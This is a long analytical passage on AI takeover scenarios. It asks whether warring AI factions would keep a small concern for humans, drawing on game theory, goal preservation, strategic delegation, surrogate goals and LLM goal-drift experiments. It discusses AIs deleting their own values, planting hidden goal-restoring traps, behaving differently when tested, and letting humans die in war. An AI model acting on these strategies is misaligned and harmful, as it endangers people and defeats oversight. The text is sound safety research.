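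Two long-lived AIs are not an evolving population. Boudry and Friederich treat empires as a marginal case of evolution, since they can grow and conquer one another without having anything like offspring. A war between two AI factions is similar. If only one faction cares about humans, and this lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 49%, there is still a 49% chance that the winner cares about humans. The disadvantage can't accumulate over generations unless the winner later splits or builds new rivals.

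Even a large number of factions might not produce many rounds of selection. Suppose 1,024 factions fight in pairs and the winners absorb the losers. After ten rounds only one faction is left. If half of them cared about humans at first, the chance that the last one cares depends on how often a caring faction beats one that doesn't care:

| Caring faction's chance against one that doesn't care | Chance that the last faction cares |
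|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 49% | About 45% |
| 40% | About 11% |
| 0% | Practically zero |

A short series of wars removes concern for humans only if that concern is a serious handicap in each war. A disadvantage of one percentage point barely matters over ten rounds. But if the caring factions always lose, only about one in 65,000 of the remaining factions would be expected to care after four rounds, which in practice means none.

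A single faction might still contain millions of copies that compete for computing power, and selection among them could continue for many generations while the faction lasted. But the faction's leading AIs could decide which copies to keep running, much as a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. If the leaders cared slightly about humans, they could favor copies that shared this concern, though copies that only pretended to share it might fool them.

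Selection among factions can last for hundreds of generations only if new independent factions keep forming. Settling distant stars could create them, because a faction could not easily command colonies that took years to answer a message. But selection would be slow. If each new settlement took 50 years and caring about humans reduced the number of settlements by 1%, the share of colonies that cared would take about 23,000 years to fall from half to 1%. The AIs near Earth would have protected the people there or let them die long before then.

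## Whether an AI that protects its goals can fight now and be kind later

Selection and careless redesign mainly threaten a concern for humans that nobody protects. An AI could protect its concern, fight exactly as its most ruthless rival does, and be kind once it has won. Premise 3 would then be true of the factions' behavior but not of their goals, and the winner of even a savage war might still care about humans.

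### Why an AI would keep its goals

*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from change, because it would serve them badly if it came to have different ones. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would later work against what it wants now, so it has good reason to resist the change.

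In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro later described how an AI would guard its goals. It would store copies of its data in different places, use error detection to catch accidental changes, and defend itself against intruders and manipulators. Bostrom adds that, for software, keeping its goals can matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular machine to last, as long as something with its goals carries on.

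Bill Hibbard proved a formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). In such proofs, an agent with goal *U* considers switching to goal *U*′. After the switch, it would follow the best plan for *U*′. Judged by *U*, that plan can be no better than the best plan for *U*, so the agent gains nothing by switching. Hibbard's agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so it keeps *U* forever.

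An AI's reason to protect its goals applies to weak goals as well as strong ones, but it protects weak goals less. If human survival makes up a millionth of what an AI values, deleting that concern loses it at most about a millionth of that value, so a slightly larger advantage would be reason enough to delete it. Omohundro mentions one such advantage, saving the storage that a rarely used part of a goal takes up. He thinks this case unlikely, and the saving would be negligible for a faction that owned the world's data centers. The faction could gain much more from deleting the concern if a rival reacted to its goals.

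In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They say an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. In a discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly gives up the chance to have one.

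Another participant distinguished two kinds of agent, both of which maximize the total value of the world's states over time. The first scores every state by the values it holds today, so it protects those values. The second scores each state by the values it holds at that time, so it would willingly switch to values that are easy to satisfy. Southan replied that AIs may well keep their goals for reasons like this, and that he denies only that rationality alone would make them do so.

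The critics seem right about any AI that wants humans to be alive a century from now. But residual concern might be just a habit of helping whoever is present, and an AI with that habit might have no reason to preserve it.

### Fighting like a ruthless faction

A faction's concern for humans would do little good if it made the faction lose. Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) suggests why the faction might not have to lose. He assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its holder can later use it for any purpose.

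Suppose one faction wants only paper clips, while its rival wants paper clips but would also slightly prefer that humans live. Both can build the same factories and missiles and make the same alliances. Their behavior differs only after the war, when the first turns the Earth into paper clips and the second leaves it alone. Until then, selection can't favor the first faction, because caring about humans hasn't made the second give anything up.

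The assumption is more plausible for two AI factions than for the humans in Christiano's essay. In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people might not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. A faction as clever as its rival would not have this problem.

### Where a caring faction cannot keep up

Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Whether they matter here depends on what kind of concern for humans a faction has.

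A faction with a rule against killing can't copy a strategy that begins with bombing a city, and obeying the rule afterward would not make up for breaking it during the war. A faction that only mildly prefers not to kill can bomb the city and accept the small loss.

Sometimes the winning strategy does the harm that a faction wants to avoid. If burning the biosphere for fuel is the quickest way to win, a faction that cares about the biosphere can burn it too, but then it has destroyed what it meant to protect. Carlsmith's example of frail dependants is similar. Humans need food, air and mild temperatures however the war is going, and a faction with weak concern for them can escape that burden only by abandoning them.

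A faction that doesn't mind what its successors want can also save the effort of checking that they keep its values. Most factions would have to check for their main goal anyway, so a concern for humans adds only one more thing to test, though it is easy to overlook. By the earlier calculation, a faction with a concern of one millionth would divert at most about two millionths of its strength to humans, including the effort of testing its successors for that concern.

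A kind faction may also be worse at making threats. Suppose a weapon gives whoever uses it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying everything both sides want. A faction that values its rival's victory more than 60% as much as its own would rather surrender than use the weapon. That could be true of a faction that cared deeply about people and expected its rival to spare them. A faction that gave people only a millionth of its concern would use the weapon, so its threats would be as believable as any other faction's.

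#### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to consume resources and spread, are the hardest rivals to copy. Suppose two factions each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one of equal size. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of their total spending on the contest. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each spends half of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy equally.

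If one of them is a locust, it spends everything. Its rival does best by spending about 41% of what it owns, which wins it only 29% of the new galaxy. The locust then has 0.71 of a galaxy and the rival has 0.59, including what it didn't spend. If the rival had also spent everything, it would have won half the new galaxy but owned less in total.

An AI that wanted only paper clips would fall behind in the same way as one that cared about humans, so locusts threaten nearly every goal. They endanger humans because they might eventually overrun a faction that protects humans.

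Physics may limit the locusts' advantage. A probe moving at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one moving at 99%, and it arrives less than 1% sooner. A probe moving at 99.99% needs more than three times as much energy as one moving at 99.9%, and it cuts the travel time by less than 0.1%. Locusts might still gain something by launching more probes, or more weapons to protect them.

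An AI that began to value growth itself, as well as what growth makes possible, might compete slightly better than before. Carlsmith thinks this could gradually push many kinds of agents toward becoming locusts, even if they didn't start out that way.

### Living people cannot wait

An AI that wants paper clips loses almost nothing by waiting until after the war to make them, since it can use the same iron then. An AI that wants today's humans to live has to protect them during the war, because it cannot save those who die before the war ends.

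Christiano's assumption doesn't cover this kind of goal, because he restricts it to an agent's long-term preferences. Wei Dai pointed out that it is easy to confuse the claim that an agent can gain as much influence as its rivals with the claim that this influence will get the agent what it wants. For a faction that cares about living people, the first claim can be true and the second false. The faction could win as much of the universe as any ruthless faction would have won, but those people might all be dead by then.

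How long people could survive the war depends on how fast industry grows and whether supplies keep reaching them. By the earlier figures, industry would make much of the Earth too hot to live on after nine or ten doublings of today's power use. If power use doubled every year, many people might survive a war that ended within eight years. If power use doubled every month, they would have about eight months. People in cities might have only weeks if the fighting cut off electricity and food deliveries.

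Fighting now and being kind later could save many people in a short war. A faction that ignored humans for three weeks and then won could start a rescue while most of them were still alive. In a long war, it would need some way to preserve people, or some part of them, until the end.

### Shelters, brain scans and genetic records

| What the faction keeps | What it could bring back | What it could not |
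|---|---|---|
| A shelter with a few thousand people | A living population, with its memories, languages and skills | Everyone outside |
| Brain scans | Digital versions of the people it scanned, if the scans are good enough | Their original bodies, and perhaps the people themselves |
| Frozen embryos or genetic records | New humans, whom machines would have to raise | Everyone alive today |

A small shelter would be easy to run. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and growing that food under lamps might take a hundred times as much electricity. Feeding 10,000 people would then need 100 megawatts, about as much as one large data center uses. A faction with a concern of one millionth, and an industry the size of humanity's today, would be willing to divert about 40 megawatts, enough for 4,000 people.

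The faction would build the shelter only if it cared about the survival of humanity as a whole. If its concern were spread evenly over 8 billion individuals, saving 4,000 of them would satisfy one two-millionth of that concern, so it might not build the shelter.

Scans could preserve far more people, but nobody today can make a scan from which a person could be restored. Even with the technology, scanning everyone within a month would require about 3,000 scans a second. If each scan took ten bytes for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, storing everyone's scans would take hundreds of times the world's present data storage. A faction with the resources of the solar system could easily manage this, but it would probably need the scans long before it had those resources.

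People disagree about whether a scan would count as survival. Some would regard a faithful running copy as themselves, and others as a stranger with their memories. A scan that nobody runs would be worse than either, and some people might prefer death to a scan that whoever owned it could run under any conditions, including cruel ones. Genetic records would preserve the species but no one now alive, since someone born from your genes after the war would be like a much younger identical twin.

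This disagreement might not matter much in peacetime. An AI willing to store people's scans would probably also be willing to keep their bodies alive, because both would take a negligible share of its resources. During a war, a faction might be able to spare the resources only for the scans, and people's survival would then depend on whether the AI considered a scan good enough.

Suppose the faction values stored scans at a fraction *q* of what it values keeping people alive, and making the scans does not weaken it. As before, *w* is its concern for human survival, *p* is its chance of winning if it lets people die, and *d* is the drop in that chance if it spares them. Scanning people and letting them die is worth *p*(1 + *qw*) to the faction, while keeping them alive is worth (*p* − *d*)(1 + *w*). It keeps them alive only if

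*w* > *d*/(*p* − *d* − *pq*),

and if the bottom of the fraction is zero or less, it never does. The table uses the earlier example, in which sparing people lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49%.

| How good the faction thinks scans are, compared with living people | Concern needed to keep people alive |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 2% |
| Half as good | 4% |
| 90% as good | 25% |
| 98% as good or better | No amount is enough |

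So a faction that can store scans of people may be more willing to let those people die. People who consider a scan survival might still welcome being scanned, if the faction wins or its rival leaves the scans alone.

### Whether the concern would last through the war

A faction that plans to be kind later must still want to be kind when the time comes. One argument against expecting this is that keeping values stable puts a faction at a disadvantage. A faction that will accept any powerful successor can redesign itself faster, copy itself more freely and send out colonies without worrying that they will rebel. Britain's American colonies, for example, rebelled but still carried its language and much of its law across a continent.

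A faction that doesn't control what its successors value is also at a disadvantage, because fewer of them will be like it. Competition might therefore favor moderate stability, in which values keep changing slowly and rivals with different values keep displacing one another. Competition would then continue to shape values, and a weak concern for humans would have to survive repeated redesigns.

A faction could partly avoid this problem by sealing away an exact copy of its original self and handing power back to it after the war. But a sealed copy learns nothing, so other versions would have to do the fighting and then be willing to step down. A faction built like today's models also couldn't simply copy its concern for humans into a new design, because these models' goals are spread through billions of numbers, along with everything else they have learned.

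Even an exact copy can pursue a different goal if it has a different history. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), gave language models a goal and tried to draw them away from it. All the models tended to drift further on long tasks with strong pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), repeated the main test with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged it to favor companies with low emissions. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 rounds.

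The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its assigned goal over 30 rounds. After reading the record of its decisions, several of the newer models continued the drift, although nobody had changed the models themselves. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. These goals came from written instructions, and goals that training instills might be more stable. But a faction that fought for years would have a much longer record of letting people die, and its later decisions might follow that record.

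In another test, which comes closer to fighting now and being kind later, Menon and colleagues instructed each model to reduce emissions at first, purely as a means to an end, and to switch to maximizing profit after a certain point. The newer models identified that point when it came, but some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not switch completely. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently made the full switch within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into profitable companies but kept their existing low-emission stocks. A victorious faction could make a similar mistake by spending its new resources on helping people while leaving its old war industry running on Earth.

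## Why an AI at war might remove its own concern or build a ruthless successor

An AI that protects its goals may still have reason to change them if a rival can see them and acts on that knowledge. The AI might then do better, judged by its present goals, if it dropped some of them or handed control to a successor without them.

### The advantage of wanting something else

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea that people can gain by binding themselves to works from 1956 and 1960 by the economist Thomas Schelling. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) calls one case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational and, in a passage quoted in *Rational Irrationality* (2005), tells the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer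 influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. The man took the drug because he loved his children, but he would be a danger to them if it never wore off.

Companies can gain a similar advantage through the managers they choose. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd worked out what owners would pay their managers to do in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

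Suppose two firms sell the same product. The margin on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units the two firms sell. A firm that wants only profit should sell half the difference between 12 and its rival's sales. If both firms do this, each sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

Now the first owner hires a manager and pays her a bonus that makes her act as if every unit earned 3 more than it does. The rival reads her contract, expects her to sell more, and cuts its own sales to 3 units, while she sells 6.

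| | Units sold by each firm | Margin per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first has an aggressive manager | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both have aggressive managers | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | About 11.5 each |

The second owner can earn more than 9 by hiring an aggressive manager too. Once each owner has chosen the best bonus given the other's choice, both earn less than they did without managers.

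Just as a firm can hire a manager who is more set on selling than its owner, an AI faction can build a successor that wants victory more than the faction does. The successor would then seize more territory or build more weapons. If the rival sees how aggressive the successor is and backs down, the builder gains. If both factions build such successors, they end up in a multipolar trap.

But a rival might not back down. Fershtman and Judd found that owners make managers less aggressive when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. In such a market, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Two factions might be in a similar position if each would respond to the other's new weapons by building more. Both could then be better off building gentler successors, although each successor might be gentle only toward the other faction.

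The manager also has an advantage because she wants more sales, not because she lacks compassion. Deleting a concern for humans with a weight of one millionth would make a faction hardly more aggressive. People might have more to fear from a successor that wanted victory for its own sake, because even if its concern for them stayed intact, it would count for less against the desire to win.

### What the rival must see

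Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of what it wants. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would probably not care how others treated it, and so would leave its goals alone. This supports the claim that any existing concern for humans is safer under a unified order.

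The two firms show why changing an agent's goal helps only if the rival sees the change. If the first owner pays the bonus secretly, the rival still sells 4 units. The manager sells 5.5, which is too many to maximize profit, and her firm earns 13.75 instead of 16.

The owner must also be unable to undo the change. Once the rival has cut its sales to 3, the first owner could earn 20.25 instead of 18 by firing the manager and selling 4.5 units. A rival that expects this will not cut its sales to 3. A faction that could restore its old goals at any time would have the same problem, because its rival would keep looking for ways to exploit those goals.

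A contract that outsiders cannot see can sometimes commit a company's agent to a course of action. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that it cannot if everyone knows that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, a contract that an owner writes only to motivate the agent or share risks can also commit the agent against rivals.

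Something similar could happen with AIs. Suppose everyone knows that the quickest way to build a good fighting AI is to train it only on winning battles. A rival could then guess that a faction's new generals do not care about humans, even without inspecting them. The faction might have chosen this training for speed, without considering how its rival would react.

#### When goals are visible and when they are not

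Economists have also studied goals that arise through selection rather than an owner's choice. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider players whose goals can differ from what actually benefits them. They prove that, when players can see one another's goals, some distortion of this kind helps a player in almost every game of the type they study, because of how opponents respond. Selection for success therefore does not eliminate such distortions.

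Their reasoning is that a small distortion does little harm by itself, while the rival's reaction to it can help much more. In the example of the two firms, a bonus of 0.3 per unit makes the manager deviate slightly from the best choice, which lowers profit by about 0.02 if nobody notices. If the rival notices, it sells a little less, and the firm's profit rises by 0.38.

The useful distortion could be spite or altruism, depending on the game. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distorted goals survive even when players see goals imperfectly. Their result suggests that visible competition can reshape goals in a way that hidden competition would not, but it does not favor ruthlessness in general.

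In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that it makes a large difference whether players can see one another's preferences. When they can, any stable outcome must be efficient for the players, because otherwise a new type could do better by cooperating with its own kind while treating everyone else as before. When preferences are hidden, an outcome can be stable only if nobody could get a higher actual payoff by acting differently. *Recent Developments in Evolution* explains that this is because, if opponents treat everyone alike, the players who do best are those who act as though they wanted only their actual payoffs.

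Efficiency is less reassuring for people after an AI takeover, because the players in that game would be the AI factions. An outcome could be ideal for all of them even if every human died.

#### Whether AIs could see one another's goals

An AI might show rivals its code, or let a program that both sides trust read the code and report only the AI's goals. Miller and colleagues add that an AI's actions would reveal a good deal even if it kept its code secret. But if the successor's goals were as hard to locate as those of today's models, a rival might have to run a copy of it through thousands of simulated wars. The copy could behave differently if it recognized the test.

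If inspection did become reliable, refusing it could be as revealing as accepting it. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. Once everybody can cast it, anyone who does not looks dishonest. Similarly, factions with no concern for humans would gladly accept inspection to prove that threats against humans could not influence them, so a faction that refused would look like one that cared.

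### What a faction would gain by not caring

Human shields work best against the factions that care most about humans. Threats to kill hostages give such a faction another reason to stop caring, because a rival could demand a power station or a fleet in return for sparing a city. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI foresees that somebody might threaten to kill many people to make it change its goals, so it gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail and makes sure that possible blackmailers know.

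An AI at war might remove its concern for humans to act faster. A missile battery that checks each target for civilians fires later than one that does not, and if the enemy's missiles arrive in seconds, the delay could get the battery destroyed. But an AI that would fire regardless of what the check found can skip the check without removing its concern. And if only its weapons need to be fast, a faction can leave concern out of them and keep it in the AIs that decide where to send them.

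A faction at war may spend effort monitoring human populations or planning how to help them afterward. If it does not expect to carry out those plans, it can save effort by stopping this work. It does not need to remove its concern for humans to do so, and it could resume the work later if it still cared.

Only hostage-taking gives a faction much reason to change its own goal, because a rival that takes hostages is responding to what the faction wants as well as to what it does.

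### Deleting a concern or overriding it

An AI can resist threats without ceasing to care about the hostages. Parfit describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's character perfectly. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he makes the other his slave. The slave can escape by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Threatening her would then be pointless, and she can go on valuing her life.

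Suppose a faction has an even chance of winning and values human survival 10% as much as everything else combined. Its rival threatens to kill all humans unless the faction gives up territory, which would lower the faction's chance of winning to 46%. In the table, a victory without humans is worth 1, a victory with humans 1.1, and a defeat 0.

| What happens | Chance of winning | Do humans live if the faction wins? | Value by the faction's original goals |
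|---|---|---|---|
| It gives in once | 46% | Yes | 0.506 |
| It gives in to a second, equal demand | 42% | Yes | 0.462 |
| It commits to ignoring threats, and the rival makes none | 50% | Yes | 0.55 |
| It ignores a threat, and the rival carries it out | 50% | No | 0.5 |
| It deletes its concern for good | 50% | No | 0.5 |

Giving in is slightly better for the faction than deleting its concern for humans if there will be only one demand, but worse if it expects a second. But ignoring threats is never worse than deleting the concern here, even if the rival carries them out, and it is better whenever the rival believes the policy and leaves people alone.

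A faction that cares only a little about humans is also in little danger from hostage-taking. If its concern is one millionth, it would accept a drop of at most about half a millionth in its chance of winning to save everyone's lives. Its rival would have to extort that much about 20,000 times to lower the faction's chance from 50% to 49%. The factions most tempted to delete their concern would therefore be those that had cared a lot. This weakens the hope that one AI will turn out much kinder than the rest.

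An AI that overrides its concern for humans by refusing all blackmail has to know what counts as blackmail. As Miller and colleagues point out, a café also withholds something unless the customer pays. An AI with too broad a rule might reject useful treaties, or refuse to give a rival something in exchange for leaving people alone. Deleting the concern avoids this problem, since an AI that does not care about humans has no reason to give anything up for them, whether the offer is blackmail or trade.

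Ignoring threats also offers no protection against a rival's mistake. In Parfit's story, the man with the bomb forgets that the other person now ignores threats, and he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. She refuses and they die. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that the philosopher David Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational even then, but later revised his view. A rival might likewise misread a faction's policy, and the people in the threatened city would die when the faction refused to give in.

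Deleting its concern for people most clearly helps a faction when a rival threatens something worse than death. Suppose the rival threatens to torture the people it holds, which the faction considers 0.1 worse than extinction. If the faction ignores the threat and the rival carries it out, the faction gets 0.4. If the faction had visibly deleted its concern, the rival would have had no reason to torture anyone, and the faction would have got 0.5. An AI could stop caring about people partly for their sake, but they would then depend on an AI with no wish to keep them alive.

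A faction might also give up its concern for humans as part of a bargain. Omohundro expects the losing side in a clash between AI armies to accept changes that preserve some of its goals rather than be destroyed. A winner that wanted the whole Earth might demand that the loser stop caring about the people on it. The loser would probably agree if it could keep a small share of the galaxy for its main goal.

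A series of reasonable bargains can even reverse an AI's goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paper clips. It joins an AI that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paper clips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They accept because the three can make so many thumbtacks together. The first AI has now failed as badly as it could by its original goal, although each change looked good to it at the time.

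The AI could have prevented this by refusing any change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. But a partner might trust it less if its original goal kept that much power over its new ones.

### Restoring the old goal after victory

A faction that deletes its concern for humans could arrange for it to return after the war, just as the father in Schelling's case would want the drug to wear off. In the numerical example, this would raise the value of deletion from 0.5 to 0.55 if the arrangement worked and people were still alive. A rival could not bring the concern back early by taking hostages, because the AI in charge during the war would not care about them.

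After the war, however, the successor might see the return of its builder's concern for humans as damage and refuse. How hard it would resist depends on what else the builder changed. If the successor differs only in lacking a weak concern for humans, restoring that concern would lose it about a billionth of its resources, the share needed to spare humans in peacetime. A built-in wish to honor the agreement, worth a millionth of everything the successor valued, would easily outweigh that loss. A successor that loved conquest for its own sake would lose much more by turning back into its builder.

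Hiding the arrangement from the successor might avoid an argument, but the successor could still go looking for it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might plant something like a computer virus to restore its old goals, and they expect an AI with changed goals to spend resources looking for such traps. Other agents would also fear a sudden reversal and trust the change less from the start.

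An open agreement seems safer for everyone. The faction could seal the restoring program in many places and promise the successor a share of the universe for letting the program run. Rivals would probably accept this if it affected only how the winner treated humans, since they would already have lost by then. But an ally might object if the successor had promised it the Earth.

Even a reliable agreement would not make the successor protect anyone during the war, so any shelters or scans would have to be somewhere it had no reason to touch.

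### Giving the rival something else to threaten

A faction could keep its concern for humans and add a harmless goal for its rivals to threaten instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named such goals *surrogate goals* in a 2017 blog post.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants to stay alive and fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She makes herself care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she stays alive. Such spheres almost never occur otherwise, so the new goal hardly affects anything else she does.

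A faction could similarly come to hate seeing its rival burn its own fuel. The rival could then threaten to burn fuel instead of a city, and if it carried out the threat, only its own fuel would be lost. For this to work, the rival has to believe that the new goal is real and find threats against it as attractive as threats against people. Baumann wants the goal to make threats neither more nor less attractive overall, because an easier target would invite extortion, and the rival might punish the faction for switching to a goal that made it a harder one.

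That balance is hard to achieve when each side has secrets. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually do not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat would be. A rival that is short of fuel but not of bombs might keep threatening cities.

The faction would also be tempted to remove the surrogate goal later, since it would be losing resources to protect something pointless. Baumann suggests making the faction value its new goals enough not to change them again. He also notes that some agents would not need to change their goals. An agent that chooses the best overall policy, instead of the best action at each moment, could decide to respond to a threat against a sphere as it would to a death threat.

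In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatened the person or business the model served. In each scenario, they compared an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on hostile advertising, with a threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both.

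Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly, but two other methods did much better. In one, the researchers trained a model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats. In the other, the model checked each scenario for a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the new version without seeing the original. Hiding the original mattered because a model that knew the real threat was harmless might have been less willing to give in.

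The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When nobody was making a threat but money might burn, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. This suggests surrogate goals are technically feasible in simple cases. But the rival in these scenarios was only a few lines of text, so the experiments did not test whether a real opponent would believe the new goal and choose to threaten it.

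Surrogate goals also leave one motive for deleting concern in place, which is to avoid losses from giving in to threats. Alice may still hand over her money to stop the sphere, just as she would have to save her life. In the example with two factions, the one that cares about people would still lose territory every time it gave in, but its refusals would no longer lead to a massacre. People in its rival's cities would gain a great deal from this, though they would still be in danger if the rival wanted their land or found them in the way.

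### Why a faction might prefer to look decent

Visible ruthlessness could make a rival back down, but it could also frighten potential allies. Miller and colleagues note that, other things being equal, people would choose the ally who cared most about treating allies well. They suggest that an AI that expected to meet equally powerful AIs from elsewhere in the universe might treat life on Earth well because those AIs could infer something about its goals from its behavior.

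If a faction deleted its concern for humans, other AIs could trust it less, even if they did not care about humans themselves. A faction that drops one goal when it gets in the way might also drop its goal of keeping promises. It could reassure them by making that goal very hard to change, but it could have used the same method to protect its concern for humans.

Potential allies might not care how an AI treated humans, who would be too weak to join any alliance. They would want to know whether it kept its word to partners as strong as itself, and its record with those partners would be better evidence of that than its treatment of humans. Some allies might care slightly about humans and prefer an ally that did too. But if their concern was also only one millionth of what they cared about, even a tiny military advantage from a ruthless ally would outweigh it.

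## Whether competition can also favor concern for others

Humans evolved under fierce competition, yet they love their friends, keep pets and sometimes help strangers. This would be hard to explain if competition always destroyed concern for others.

Millidge bases much of his talk on the argument that many of the feelings people value became common because they helped in competition. Affection leads animals to help partners who will later help them. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, which adults can teach to children.

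On this view, kindness can survive competition. Millidge thinks that *slack*, meaning resources and security beyond what survival in competition demands, mostly lets values drift at random. Hanson and Alexander think nearly the opposite, that slack protects values like kindness. They could all be partly right. Competition may have given people sympathy for friends who could repay them, and slack may have let people extend it to those who could not.

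### Millidge's conditions

Millidge lists six conditions for competition to lead to such values, and worries that AIs might not meet some of them. The last column of the table applies each condition to humans after a takeover.

| Condition | Would AI factions meet it? | Would humans meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power, so that the others can restrain the strongest | Not if one pulls far ahead | No |
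| Gains from working together | Less so if one wants only paper clips and another only staplers | Hardly, once machines do all the work |
| A danger of cheating that the parties must guard against | Perhaps not, if they can read each other's minds | Yes, but they could not tell when an AI was cheating |
| Memory and reputation | Yes, probably better than people do | Only in part, since they could not punish an AI with a bad record |
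| Good communication | Yes, they could share thoughts directly | Poorly, because speech is slow |
| Too little computing power to work out every case, so that they rely on rules like "do not kill" | Perhaps not | Yes, but the AIs might not rely on such rules |

AIs that do not meet the conditions about cheating and computing power could still cooperate better than people do. Millidge imagines AIs that constantly calculate when to betray one another and perhaps never find a time when it would benefit them. They would have something like a civilization, but not values in the moral philosopher's sense. Humans would have little protection from these AIs, because the same calculation favors betrayal when the other side cannot retaliate.

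Several people objected to Millidge's argument in the online discussion of his talk. One saw no good reason to think that the AIs' coalitions and affections would include humans. He compared the AIs to corporations, whose ability to make agreements is useful, although a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge conceded that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans," but he still thinks it may be a common result of competition.

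His remedies include making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that those AIs can band together against the ones that don't, and connecting human brains directly to the AIs' society. The connection would help people and AIs communicate, but it would not give people anything the AIs wanted.

Cooperation among AIs could still preserve a concern for humans that one of them already had. Millidge suggests that AIs might merge and pursue a mixture of their goals. If one faction had a tenth of the bargaining power and a concern for humans of one millionth, the merged AI might have a concern of one ten-millionth. That is still a hundred times the billionth or so it would need to spare humans in peacetime.

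### How helping others evolves

Biologists have found several ways natural selection can favor animals that help others. In the simplest models, helping reduces the helper's number of offspring by *c* and increases the other animal's by *b*. Hendrycks reviews the main ways and doubts that any would lead AIs to help humans.

Kinship is the best known. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

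*rb* > *c*,

where *r* measures how much likelier than average the relative is to carry the same gene. For full siblings *r* is one half, so an animal can give up one offspring if its sibling gains more than two. For exact copies of an AI, *r* is 1, and they might cooperate as closely as the cells of a body. Between an AI and a human it is about zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

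Unrelated animals can gain by trading favors, which biologists call direct reciprocity. If *w* is the chance that two partners will meet again, helping can last when

*wb* > *c*.

This assumes that each partner can do as much for the other. When one is much weaker, cooperation depends on how much it can give back. Sparing humans in peacetime might take a billionth of an AI's resources, so people would have to offer it more than that in return. An AI that used all the Sun's light would have about 20 trillion times as much power as people use now. Even if people handed over everything they had, they would repay only about one part in 20,000 of what the AI gave up. Hendrycks compares this to our relations with ravens, which we rarely cooperate with because they can do little for us.

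Helping can also bring rewards from third parties who hear about it. This works if

*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the others learn what the helper did. Reputation is more promising for humans because they do not have to repay anything themselves. Other AIs could reward a faction for treating people well, and in peacetime a very small reward would be enough. However, those AIs would need a reason to care how the faction treated people. Hendrycks expects AIs to trade favors with one another and leave humans out.

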